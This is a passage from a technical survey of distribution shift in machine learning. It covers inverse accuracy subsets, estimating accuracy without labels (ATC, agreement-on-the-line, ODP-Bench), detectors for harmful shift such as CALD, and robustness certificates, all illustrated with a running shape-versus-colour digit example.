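The second part keeps the subset close to the chosen size. For each test set, the table shows the largest subset that reached a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

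| OOD test set | Correlation on whole set | Largest inverse subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs (VLCS) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
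| Camera-trap pictures | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays have an inverse subset that covers more than half the data, but the effect there is strong, with a correlation of −0.83 on a slightly smaller subset containing 70% of the images. The evidence is much weaker for hospital 5 and for the sketches, where the rank correlation is positive. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say using ranks leaves their conclusions unchanged, but that claim seems too strong for these two sets.

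### Whether the selection could create the effect

Someone who chooses examples after seeing the results can find some on which good models did badly. With few models and many examples, there would be many of these by chance alone. The main safeguard in OODSelect is to hold out some of the models. It searches for examples using 60% of the models, tunes the search on another 20%, and computes the correlations in the table on the remaining 20%. A subset that only reflected chance errors by the first group should not produce a negative correlation in the last.

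Further checks address other explanations:

- Random subsets of the same size mostly kept a strong positive correlation, so taking a smaller sample does not explain the reversal.
- Subsets of the most often misclassified examples usually had a correlation near zero or above, so OODSelect is not just finding hard or mislabelled images.
- On the chest X-rays, the reversal persisted, though with a different strength, when the search and the final test used different families of network.
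- Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would produce.

These checks make luck an unlikely explanation for the larger effects. However, they held out models and used the same examples throughout, so the results do not show that a new batch of patients would contain a similar group, or that anyone could recognise its members without already knowing which models had failed on them.

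One can also construct an inverse subset that would pass all these checks. In the family between Models A and B, relying on colour raises accuracy on the *training* distribution from 75% to 85%. Removing every image on which colour is right and shape is wrong leaves 79% of the images, on which Model A scores 95% and Model B 81%. New members of the family would show the same downward trend, because it comes from the rules they use, not from luck. Random subsets would still show an upward trend, and the hardest images, on which both rules fail, would show none.

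Colour is a shortcut in this case, but the calculation would be the same if colour were the legitimate feature and shape the unreliable one. An inverse subset shows that models with different accuracies use different rules, but not which rule is at fault. Kaplun and colleagues give an example with a harmless cause, in which a picture labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a football, and only the better models notice the ball and get the label "wrong". Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues describe a large inverse subset as evidence of "latent structure or spurious shortcuts", but their checks support latent structure better than spurious shortcuts.

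The size of a subset can also mislead, because a model's lower average may come from a small part of it. In the colour example, the two models give the same answer on most of the 79%, and the whole reversal comes from the 11% of all images on which only shape gives the right answer. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital did worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This result is an average over the group, so the models may not have done worse on each patient in it.

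An inverse subset matters most when it corresponds to a group that could make up much of some real deployment. The X-ray subset may correspond to such a group. A finding labelled "Pleural Other", which concerns the lining of the lungs, was present in 68% of its images and 61% of the whole set, while the share of images with no abnormal finding was nearly the same in both. The model with the best overall score might do badly at a clinic that sees many patients with this finding. But a seven-point difference is not enough to identify the affected patients, and language models gave inconsistent results when asked to describe the subsets of ordinary photographs.

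### From many models to one

The correlation is measured across many models, but a developer usually has to judge one. How much it helps depends first on how widely the models' accuracy varies. In the satellite example, R² was 0.984 across models that ranged from poor to good. Among models spread over only a tenth of that range, the same scatter around the line would reduce R² to about 0.38. Developers typically choose among candidates with similar scores, where the correlation helps least. The 100 BERT copies in the previous section are an extreme case, since they nearly tied on the ordinary test.

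The model must also be of the same kind as those used to fit the line. Miller and colleagues found that models trained on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training followed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. On wildlife photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different trend from networks trained from scratch. It is harder still to tell which line a model trained on much of the web should follow. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested models trained on images and text together and found no reversal on the OODSelect subsets. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because both test sets may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

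Even for a model that does belong, the line estimates accuracy on only one new distribution. It cannot show that the model is sound across a shift set, because the slope may be different, or negative, for another distribution in the set. Models A and B lie on a perfect upward line under the mild shift, but you can't tell from that plot which of them will fall to 10% accuracy when the colours reverse.

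To fit the line for a new hospital, an evaluator needs labelled images from that hospital, and it would be simpler to test the model on those images directly. The line saves work only if the evaluator can reuse one from a similar shift, or can replace the labels with something else, such as how often different models agree.

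## Estimating accuracy on new data without labels

A hospital considering a tumour detector usually has plenty of its own slides but nobody with time to label them. It may also know how well the detector did on labelled slides from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new data using only the trained model, labelled data from the training distribution and unlabelled new data.

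### Counting the confident answers

A classifier normally gives each class a probability, and its confidence on an input is the highest of these. The simplest estimate of its accuracy on new data is its average confidence there, so a model that is 80% confident on average would have an estimated accuracy of 80%. But neural networks are often overconfident on such data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that this estimate was off by an average of 6.0 percentage points for natural variants of ImageNet and 11.9 points for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, even after they rescaled the confidences to fit data from the training distribution.

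They propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out familiar data. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 images right.
2. Choose a threshold *t* so that the model's confidence is above *t* on 900 of those 1,000 images. Suppose *t* is 0.7.
3. Count the share of new images on which confidence is above 0.7. If it is 780 out of 1,000, the estimate is 78%.

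Some of the 900 confident answers will be wrong, and some of the 100 unconfident ones will be right. The chosen threshold makes these two numbers equal on the familiar data, so they cancel. The estimate is correct on the new data if they are equal there too.

The average errors fell to 0.8 points on the ImageNet variants and 3.9 on corrupted CIFAR-10 when the score was negative entropy, which uses all the class probabilities, instead of the highest probability alone. ATC did much worse when the new images showed kinds of animal or object that were absent from training. On one dataset of living things, the average error was 4.2 points for shifts within the familiar kinds and 11.4 for new kinds. On a dataset of non-living things, the average error rose from 10.3 to 18.3 points.

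ATC uses the same threshold for every class, which can be too crude. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) shows a bird classifier whose predictions were reliable at much lower confidence for one class than for the other. Its method learns which regions of the model's raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, go with correct answers. On one set of Amazon reviews, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.0 points, against 5.9 for ATC, but on corrupted CIFAR-100 images they were off by 6.6, against 3.9. More detailed patterns learned from the familiar data may not carry over to the new data.

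### Using agreement in place of accuracy

Fitting Miller and colleagues' line between old and new accuracy requires labels from the new distribution. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They took pairs of neural networks and measured how often the two gave the same answer, which requires no labels. Wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement followed one too, with almost the same slope *a* and intercept *b*:

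Φ⁻¹(new agreement) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + *b*

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *b*

An evaluator can therefore fit *a* and *b* to the agreements and apply them to a model's known accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of CIFAR-like photographs, the agreement line has *a* = 0.857 and *b* = −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, this line gives an estimated accuracy of 88.6% on the new photographs, while the true accuracy line gives 87.9%.

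A refined version also uses the new agreements of the particular model under evaluation. For each pair of models, the two lines together imply that

average Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(new agreement) + *a* × [average Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(old agreement)],

where the averages are over the two models. Three or more models give enough equations to solve for each model's new accuracy. The models can even be saved versions from a single training run, although the estimates are then slightly worse.

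The method was off by 1.3 points on average on the satellite images from WILDS, where agreement followed a line closely (R² = 0.995). On the Camelyon17 tumour slides, agreement barely followed a line (R² = 0.23) and the average error was 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for ATC. Baek and colleagues present the linear fit as a built-in check, because an evaluator can measure it without labels and distrust the estimate if the fit is poor.

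The check relies on an observed regularity that nobody has fully explained and that seems specific to neural networks. For random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods, the agreement line and the accuracy line had different slopes.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Model B answers by colour alone, and about half of the images are red and half green both in training and under the shift, so it is as confident under the shift as before. Suppose that irrelevant details, such as the thickness of a stroke, make it slightly more confident on some images than on others. ATC sets its confidence threshold so that 85% of the familiar images are above it. About 85% of the shifted images are above it too, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 85%, when the true accuracy is 10%. For Model A, ATC correctly estimates 75%. An evaluator who compared the two estimates would therefore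 choose Model B, even though it is far less accurate under the shift.

Estimates based on agreement fail as well. If every network in the collection has learned to use colour, they all still agree under the shift and the estimate is again about 85%. A more varied collection can also mislead. For example, five members of the family between Models A and B could answer by colour on none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the images, each picking its images independently. Shape and colour point to the same label on 67.5% of the training images and 30% of the shifted ones, so every pair agrees less often under the shift. But the pairs that agreed most before still agree most, and the ten pairs pass the check because they lie close to an upward line, with an R² of 0.99. The line predicts 67% accuracy for Model B and 46% for Model A, whereas the true figures are 10% and 75%. Baek and colleagues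 left such negative accuracy trends for future study.

These failures have a general cause. Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, unlabelled data cannot determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier, even if the evaluator knows the training distribution perfectly and has unlimited unlabelled data. Their argument for two classes is short:

1. Suppose that two different relations between inputs and right answers are both compatible with everything the evaluator knows.
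2. Consider a classifier that, wherever the two relations differ, gives the answer that is more likely under the second.
3. This classifier is more accurate if the second relation holds than if the first does.
4. The evaluator's data is the same in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate in both, and at least one of the estimates is wrong.

The two models show how far apart the possibilities can be. Suppose an evaluator sees only that shape and colour now point to the same label on 30% of images. At least three different shifts would produce exactly these unlabelled images:

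| What the shift did | Accuracy of Model A | Accuracy of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the colours, so that colour is right 10% of the time and shape 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Made conflicts between shape and colour more common, with the right answers as in training | 53% | 74% |
| Made shape misleading, so that shape is right 10% of the time and colour 75% | 10% | 75% |

The two models disagree on 70% of the unlabelled images. Because there are only two possible labels, one model must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 70%. The evaluator therefore knows that at least one model is now wrong on 35% or more of the images, but not which one.

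An evaluator who assumes enough about the shift can estimate accuracy without new labels. Under covariate shift, if every new input could also have occurred in training, the evaluator can weight each labeled example from the training distribution by how many times as common it is in the new data, and compute the weighted error. This gives the middle row of the table. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so the weights depend on the class instead.

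Garg and colleagues show that no single method can handle both cases without knowing which one applies. For example, a clinic might start to see more patients with a cough. If dusty air is the cause, a cough may now be weaker evidence of flu. If flu is spreading, it is stronger evidence. The patients' symptoms could be the same either way.

They also describe a case in which ATC estimates accuracy correctly even though the classifier uses a shortcut. The classifier also uses a feature that always indicates the right answer. When the two features conflict, they push its output in opposite directions and its confidence drops. All of its errors, and all of its answers with confidence below the threshold, come from these conflicts. If conflicts become twice as common, the errors and the below-threshold answers both double, so the estimate stays correct.

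ATC can therefore work for a model that relies partly on a shortcut, as long as the model also uses the right feature and becomes less confident when the two conflict. Model B doesn't meet this condition because it ignores shape completely. Even for a model that does, the estimate can be too high if the right feature is less distinct in the new data.

### Ten methods on 29 datasets

How much these limits matter in practice depends on which shifts occur. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten estimation methods on 29 out-of-distribution datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each method and dataset, they ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy, and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

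*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, and −1 that they are exactly reversed. Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if *ρ* is above 0.7. They used ranks because many of the methods give a score and not a percentage. This makes the benchmark more useful for choosing between models than for judging one, since a method that put every model's accuracy 30 points too high could still have a correlation of 1.

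The table shows eight of the datasets. COTT, in the fifth column, compares the mix of labels the model predicts on new data with the true mix in familiar data.

| Dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Noise, blur and other corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| PACS | Artistic style | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 5 |
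| iWildCam | Camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

On CIFAR-10-C, even the tenth method had a correlation of −0.83, so its ranking was informative but reversed. Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruptions like these, and some had compared only models of the same design, which gives much higher correlations. Across all 29 datasets, agreement-on-the-line was effective on 20 and ATC on 19, but most of the other methods did far worse. Only slightly more than a third of method and dataset combinations had a correlation above 0.7.

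Results were worst on the three datasets whose test sets consist entirely of a group that contradicts a shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair. Most blond people in the training data are women, but the test set consists of blond men. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate blond hair with women and therefore classify blond men as "not blond" with high confidence. A model that relied more on the shortcut would then be more confident and more often wrong, which could produce a negative correlation. Three of the ten correlations were negative on CelebA, and six of the ten were negative on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

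Another possible explanation is that every image in these three tests has the same right label, which breaks COTT's assumption that the mix of labels changes little. Yu and colleagues therefore measured five other methods on single categories of PACS, where the test images also share one label but there is no strong shortcut. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so a single-label test does not by itself make these five methods fail. This supports the shortcut explanation, although PACS differs from CelebA in other ways too. The correlations for CelebA and CheXpert are also less precise than they look. Each is based on 30 models, with five random seeds for each of six combinations of architecture and pretraining, so it depends a good deal on how the method ordered those six combinations.

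The success on NICO++ fits the same explanation. Image backgrounds in NICO++ vary a lot, but Yu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the relation between images and labels changes relatively little.

An evaluator with one model may want to know where it will do worst. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tried this with classifiers of offensive tweets from 15 American cities and of Amazon reviews from 15 product categories. They gave a language model examples of a classifier's right and wrong answers, had it predict the classifier's errors on new texts, and ranked the cities or product categories by predicted error rate. These rankings were better than rankings based on how much the language had changed. They were most reliable when the true accuracies were far apart and when the predicted errors matched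 the real ones, but an evaluator can't check either condition without labels.

### Testing only for harm

A hospital that already uses a model may only need to know whether the model's accuracy has dropped. An ordinary statistical test for a change in the inputs is a poor guide, because it also flags the many changes that do no harm. Tests for harmful shift are meant to flag only changes that make the model perform worse.

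Detectron, a method from 2022, trains a small group of additional models to match the original model's performance on familiar data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new batch. If the training data largely determines the answers on that batch, the additional models cannot disagree much without making errors on familiar data. Detectron raises an alarm if they disagree far more easily than they would on a familiar batch, which means the original model's answers on the new batch had little support from its training. Other researchers have derived error bounds from the same idea under further assumptions.

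Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) developed a monitor of this type, D3M, in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*. They prove how much data it needs to detect harmful shifts with high probability, and report few false alarms under harmless shifts. Their tests included a large hospital dataset from internal medicine.

Such tests need a version for tabular foundation models, which read a table of labelled examples as a prompt and predict the missing labels without any further training. Retraining a copy of such a model for each table would be too expensive. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, instead adjust only the model's last layers for 50 steps, with two aims: to stay correct on a small labelled "anchor" set, and to contradict the model's own earlier answers on the new batch. On a familiar batch, the two aims conflict and the error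 on the anchor set stays high. On a shifted batch they interfere less, so the anchor error falls. The method, CALD, first repeats the procedure on 50 familiar batches and then raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor error is among the lowest 5%. If the evaluator fixes all settings in advance, the probability of a false alarm on familiar data is at most

0.05 + 1/(50 + 1) ≈ 7%.

CALD was tested on 14 datasets in two versions, each using a different foundation model. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy dropped by more than 4.8 points. The better of the two versions raised an alarm at least 99% of the time on six of the seven harmful shifts, and 71% of the time on the seventh. The choice of foundation model mattered a lot. On Camelyon17, one version detected the shift every time and the other only 19% of the time.

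The better version raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four of the seven harmless shifts. But both versions raised false alarms on nearly every batch of bank-marketing data, where accuracy dropped by 4.4 points, and on nearly every batch of hospital readmissions, where accuracy rose. The 7% limit does not apply here because it covers only batches from the familiar distribution. It also does not cover the main experiments, in which the researchers used known shifted data to choose one setting, though a fixed setting performed similarly on average.

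Some false alarms seem unavoidable. A shift changes a model's accuracy by making the inputs it gets wrong more or less common, but CALD reacts to changes anywhere in the inputs and has no labels showing which ones the model gets wrong. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues conclude that no monitor of this kind can perfectly distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

Concept shift is outside CALD's scope, and Model B shows why it is a problem for disagreement tests generally. The shifted images contain no new combination of shape and colour, so additional models that have to match Model B's answers on the familiar images will also match them on the shifted ones. A strict disagreement test would therefore not detect the fall in accuracy from 85% to 10%.

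### Adding a second, stronger model

Recent estimators also use a second model with much broader training. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP or SigLIP, both trained on large collections of captioned images. Its method, FRAP, rescales the second model's outputs to make its confidence comparable with the first model's. It then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident on the image. FRAP scores each image by the overlap between this average and the first model's own probabilities, instead of by confidence, and uses a threshold to turn the scores into an accuracy estimate, as ATC does.

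With CLIP as the second model, FRAP's average error over 18 test settings was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for COTT and 8.5 for ATC. FRAP had the lowest error in six of the settings. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, its error was 2.1 points, compared with 7.0 for the best older method. But on handwritten digits its error was 12.4 points, while a simple comparison of average confidences had an error of 2.0. When the researchers replaced CLIP with random outputs, FRAP's average error rose to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. So some of FRAP's advantage over ATC comes from how it combines and scores the outputs rather than from what CLIP has learned.

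The impossibility result still applies if the evaluator uses a second model, because that model's answers depend on the same unlabelled images and stay the same whichever relation between images and labels holds. Suppose the second model recognises digits by shape and the evaluator treats its answers as the right labels. Shape and colour agree on 30% of the shifted images, so Model B's estimated accuracy is 30%. Its true accuracy is 10%, so this is a much better warning than an estimate of 85%. But if the shift had made shape misleading instead, the estimate would still be 30%, and Model B's true accuracy would be 75%.

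The evaluator has replaced an assumption about the shift with one about the second model. The new assumption is often better, because the meaning of a written "7" is unlikely to change and a broadly trained model may well recognise it in any colour, but it is a poor one if both models rely on the same shortcut. Li, Zhao and colleagues likewise link FRAP's weaker results to the limits of the second model's generalisation.

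Labeling some of the new data avoids this problem, and an evaluator may not need many labels to rule out a severe drop in accuracy. If Model B were still 85% accurate, it would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting ten or fewer of 20 randomly chosen images right. At its true accuracy of 10%, it would typically get two right.

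## Guarantees that cover a whole set of shifts

Labelling twenty images can expose a severe drop in accuracy at one hospital. A company that sells a tumour detector to hundreds of hospitals would have to repeat the exercise at each of them, and it cannot label images from a scanner that nobody has built yet. A certificate bounds the failure rate for every distribution in a shift set at once. Most certificates have the same form. For a model *f*, a training distribution *P* and a distance *r*,

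if distance(*P*, *Q*) ≤ *r*, then expected loss of *f* on *Q* ≤ *C*(*r*, *P*).

The loss measures how bad an answer is. If it is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the failure rate. The model is then sound for all distributions within distance *r* if *C*(*r*, *P*) is below the chosen limit.

### A certificate from ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a model passes all 10,000 tests drawn at random from the training distribution. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This chance is 5% at *p* ≈ 0.03% and smaller for any higher *p*, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate on the training distribution is at most about 0.03%.

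Now suppose that use makes no input more than 100 times as common as it was in the tests, and that the right answer to each input stays the same. Write *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) for the shares of input *x* in the tests and in use. Then

failure rate in use = sum of *Q*(*x*) over failing inputs ≤ 100 × sum of *P*(*x*) over failing inputs ≤ 3%.

In the worst case, all the failing inputs become 100 times as common. The evaluator doesn't need to know which inputs those are. If a 5% failure rate is tolerable, the same calculation shows that the model can withstand any shift that makes inputs up to about 167 times as common. At a factor of about 3,300, the bound reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. A prompt that gets past a chatbot's refusals could easily become that much more common once users share it online.

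*P*(*x*) is zero for inputs that the tests could never contain, so no factor is large enough and there is no bound. For example, testing a model on ten thousand red and green digits without an error gives no guarantee for blue digits.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that *n* tests without a failure certify that a model's failure rate is at most *α*, with confidence 1 − *γ*, if (1 − *α*)^*n* ≤ *γ*. A 10% limit therefore takes only 29 clean tests at 95% confidence. A model that sometimes fails needs many more. In one of the paper's calculations, an evaluator wants to certify the 10% limit separately for 50 groups. For an 80% chance of certification, each group needs 450 labelled examples if the model is wrong 5% of the time, and 13,407 if it is wrong 9% of the time.

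Model B, which answers by colour alone, shows why the right answers have to stay the same. It fails on images whose colour does not match the label. Reversing the colours raises the share of such images from 15% to 90%. Multiplying the original 15% failure rate by this factor of six gives exactly Model B's new failure rate, 90%, but the calculation uses the labels. Without them, an evaluator sees only that the share of images on which shape and colour conflict rose from 32.5% to 70%, a factor of about 2.2, and calculates a bound of 32%, far below the actual 90%.

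### Certificates that need only the error rate

The largest factor between two distributions depends on a single extreme input. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, which compares the distributions as a whole:

*H*(*P*, *Q*)² = 1 − sum of √(*P*(*z*) × *Q*(*z*)) over all labelled examples *z*.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no examples in common. If a model's error rate on *P* is *e*, then on every *Q* within Hellinger distance *r*

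error rate ≤ *e* + 2*r*(1 − *r*²)√(2 − *r*²) × √(*e*(1 − *e*)) + *r*²(2 − *r*²)(1 − 2*e*),

provided that *r*² ≤ 1 − √*e*. A further version allows for sampling error.

The formula treats the model as a black box, so it works for networks of any size. Weber and colleagues computed certificates for a large ImageNet classifier and for language models, whereas earlier methods could handle only small networks. They also tried a version of Coloured MNIST in which colour fully determines the class in training and the test set reverses the colours. If a share *s* of the images has reversed colours, a classifier that relies on colour alone misclassifies that share. The formula's bound is also *s*, so no better bound is possible in that case.

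For Model B, the distance between the training distribution and the reversed colours is 0.584, and the formula gives 90%, which again matches the model's actual error rate. For Model A, which answers by shape, the same distance gives 96%, although its error rate stays at 25%, because the certificate has to cover every shift of that size, including one that makes shape misleading. For a given *r*, the certificate depends only on the error rate on the training distribution, so ranking models by certificate always gives the same order as ranking them by held-out error. A buyer can use it to judge how much shift would be dangerous, but not to find out that Model A withstands the colour reversal and Model B does not.

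Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate is more pessimistic than necessary when only the inputs or only the class proportions can change. Model A's certificate of 25% in the first section came from a much narrower shift set, in which only the colours could change. A certificate can tell the two models apart only if it uses a distance that reflects which changes are possible.

### Measuring how far examples have to move

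The Wasserstein distance relies on a chosen measure of how far apart two examples are. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn the first distribution into the second. It can be small even if the two distributions have no examples in common, so a certificate based on it can cover inputs that never occurred in training.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, build such a certificate into training:

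1. Take a training example *z*₀.
2. Search for a changed example *z* that makes loss(*z*) − *γ* × cost(*z*, *z*₀) as large as possible. The penalty *γ* discourages large changes.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on *z*.

Call the largest value found in step 2 *φ*(*z*₀). By definition, the loss on any changed example is at most *φ*(*z*₀) + *γ* × cost. Averaging over the cheapest way of turning *P* into *Q* gives, for every *Q* within distance *r*,

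expected loss on *Q* ≤ average of *φ* on *P* + *γr*.

The proof requires the true maximum in step 2. Finding it is easy if the loss varies smoothly with the input and *γ* is large, but a large *γ* makes the bound rise quickly with *r*. The search is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common component whose output has a kink, meaning no efficient method is known. Sinha and colleagues therefore offer guarantees only for small to moderate shifts.

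On ordinary handwritten digits, their network kept at least 99% test accuracy. It resisted small deliberate distortions better than networks trained by other methods, but did worse than some of them against large distortions. The full certified bound also includes a term for sampling error, which their plots omit. They concede that this bound may be too large for practical use where security is critical.

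Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid the difficult search by adding randomness when the model is in use. To protect an image classifier against colour changes, they multiply each image's red, green and blue intensities by random factors before classifying it. Two versions of a picture with slightly different colours then produce almost the same range of randomised pictures, so the classifier must be right about equally often on both. For random changes with standard deviation *σ*, measured in doublings of intensity, and a shift of average size *r*,

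change in accuracy ≤ erf(*r* ÷ (2√2 *σ*)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. With *σ* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, accuracy can fall by at most 20 points. The guarantee applies to the randomised classifier and requires nothing of the network inside it. On CIFAR-10, computing a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

In one variant, the classifier receives only one randomly chosen colour channel, and its certified accuracy is 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, presumably because rescaling the channel's brightest value to 1 removes the effect of that colour's strength.

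The same trick separates the two models. If an evaluator gives every digit a random colour, red or green, before either model sees it, Model A still scores 75% and Model B falls to 50%. Both figures hold for any recolouring of the original images, including the reversed colours, because the random colour replaces whatever colour the shift gave them. Kumar and colleagues call the shifts they cover covariate shifts, since each image keeps its label while its appearance changes. But such a shift can also change which label is right for an image with a given appearance, as reversing the colours does.

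These guarantees require someone to name the possible changes in advance and describe them mathematically. Kumar and colleagues did this for colour, hue, brightness and saturation, and left weather, facial expressions and user preferences to future work.

### A bound with a term that nobody can observe

An evaluator who already has unlabelled data from the new distribution can measure part of the shift instead of assuming its size. The classic result is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a class of possible classifiers, such as all the rules that use shape and colour. For each pair in the class, they compare how often the two disagree on the old inputs and on the new ones. Let *D* be the largest change in disagreement for any pair. Leaving out sampling error, every classifier *f* in the class satisfies

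error on *Q* ≤ error on *P* + *D* + *λ*,

where *λ* is the lowest total error, on *P* and *Q* added together, that any single classifier in the class achieves.

The proof takes three steps. Let *h* be the classifier that achieves *λ*.

1. On *Q*, the error of *f* is at most the error of *h* plus the rate at which *f* and *h* disagree, because wherever *f* is wrong, either *h* is wrong too or the two disagree.
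2. The rate of disagreement on *Q* is at most the rate on *P* plus *D*.
3. On *P*, the rate of disagreement is at most the error of *f* plus the error of *h*.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of *h* making up *λ*.

In principle, unlabelled data is enough to measure *D*, but *λ* needs labels because it includes an error on the new distribution. For the two models, the best single rule across both distributions is shape, which is wrong 25% of the time on each, so *λ* is 50%. The disagreement between shape and colour rises from 32.5% to 70%, so *D* is 37.5%. Model B's bound is then 15% + 37.5% + 50% = 102.5%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. An evaluator who assumed that *λ* was close to zero would get about 52.5%, well below the model's true error of 90%.

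Ben-David and colleagues expect *λ* to be small in the cases where adapting a model makes sense. They say that if no classifier in the class does well on both distributions, there is no hope of finding a good one by training on the old data alone. This expectation is reasonable for deciding how to train a model, but it helps much less in deciding whether a given model is safe, because a large *λ* is the danger an evaluator wants to rule out.

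### A bound from trained disagreement

*D* is also hard to compute for neural networks, and it is usually too large to be useful because it covers every pair of classifiers. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the error of one particular classifier instead. Their method, DIS², belongs to the same family as the disagreement tests in the previous section, but it produces a number where those raise an alarm. The derivation is short:

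1. For two classifiers *f* and *g*, define the disagreement discrepancy Δ(*f*, *g*) as their rate of disagreement on *Q* minus their rate on *P*.
2. Let *y* be the true labelling. An error of *f* is a disagreement with *y*, so error on *Q* = error on *P* + Δ(*f*, *y*).
3. The last term is unknown. Train a second classifier, the critic *g*, to agree with *f* on the old data and disagree with it on the new data as much as possible.
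4. Assume that Δ(*f*, *y*) ≤ Δ(*f*, *g*).
5. Then error on *Q* ≤ error on *P* + Δ(*f*, *g*).

The argument for step 4 is that the critic is chosen solely to make the discrepancy large, while the true labels are not. So if even the critic cannot make *f* look bad without contradicting the old data, the true labels probably don't make it look bad either.

With *n* old examples and *m* new ones, sampling error adds

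√((*n* + 4*m*) × ln(1/*δ*) ÷ (2*nm*)),

where *δ* is the permitted chance that the sample is misleading. At *δ* = 1%, this is 3.4 points with 10,000 examples of each kind. With only 68 new images, as in the smallest of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, it is about 19 points.

The bound was tested on 11 image datasets, with critics that were linear functions of either the network's internal features or its final outputs. The table compares these bounds with two estimates from the previous section. Domain-adversarial training penalises a network for features that distinguish old data from new.

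| Method | Average gap from true error, other training | True error within prediction | Average gap, domain-adversarial training | True error within prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 10.8 points | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% | 8.4 points | 18% |
| DIS², final outputs | 15.0 points | 99% | 9.4 points | 75% |
| DIS², internal features | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points | 100% |

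ATC's estimates are closer on average, but they understated the error in 70% of the ordinary cases. The bound from final outputs held in almost all of those cases, though it typically overstated the error by about 15 points. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the weaker result for domain-adversarial training. If the features barely distinguish old data from new, no critic can agree with the model on the old data and disagree with it on the new, so the discrepancy is small whether or not the model is accurate.

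Model B shows what step 4 assumes. We ignore sampling error and let the critic use both shape and colour. In the first case, shape determines the label exactly, with no randomly flipped labels. Shape and colour then conflict on 15% of the training images and 90% of the shifted ones. The best critic answers by shape, so the discrepancy is 75 percentage points and the bound is 15% + 75% = 90%, which equals the model's true error on the shifted images. The shift has only made conflicts more common, without changing the correct label for any image.

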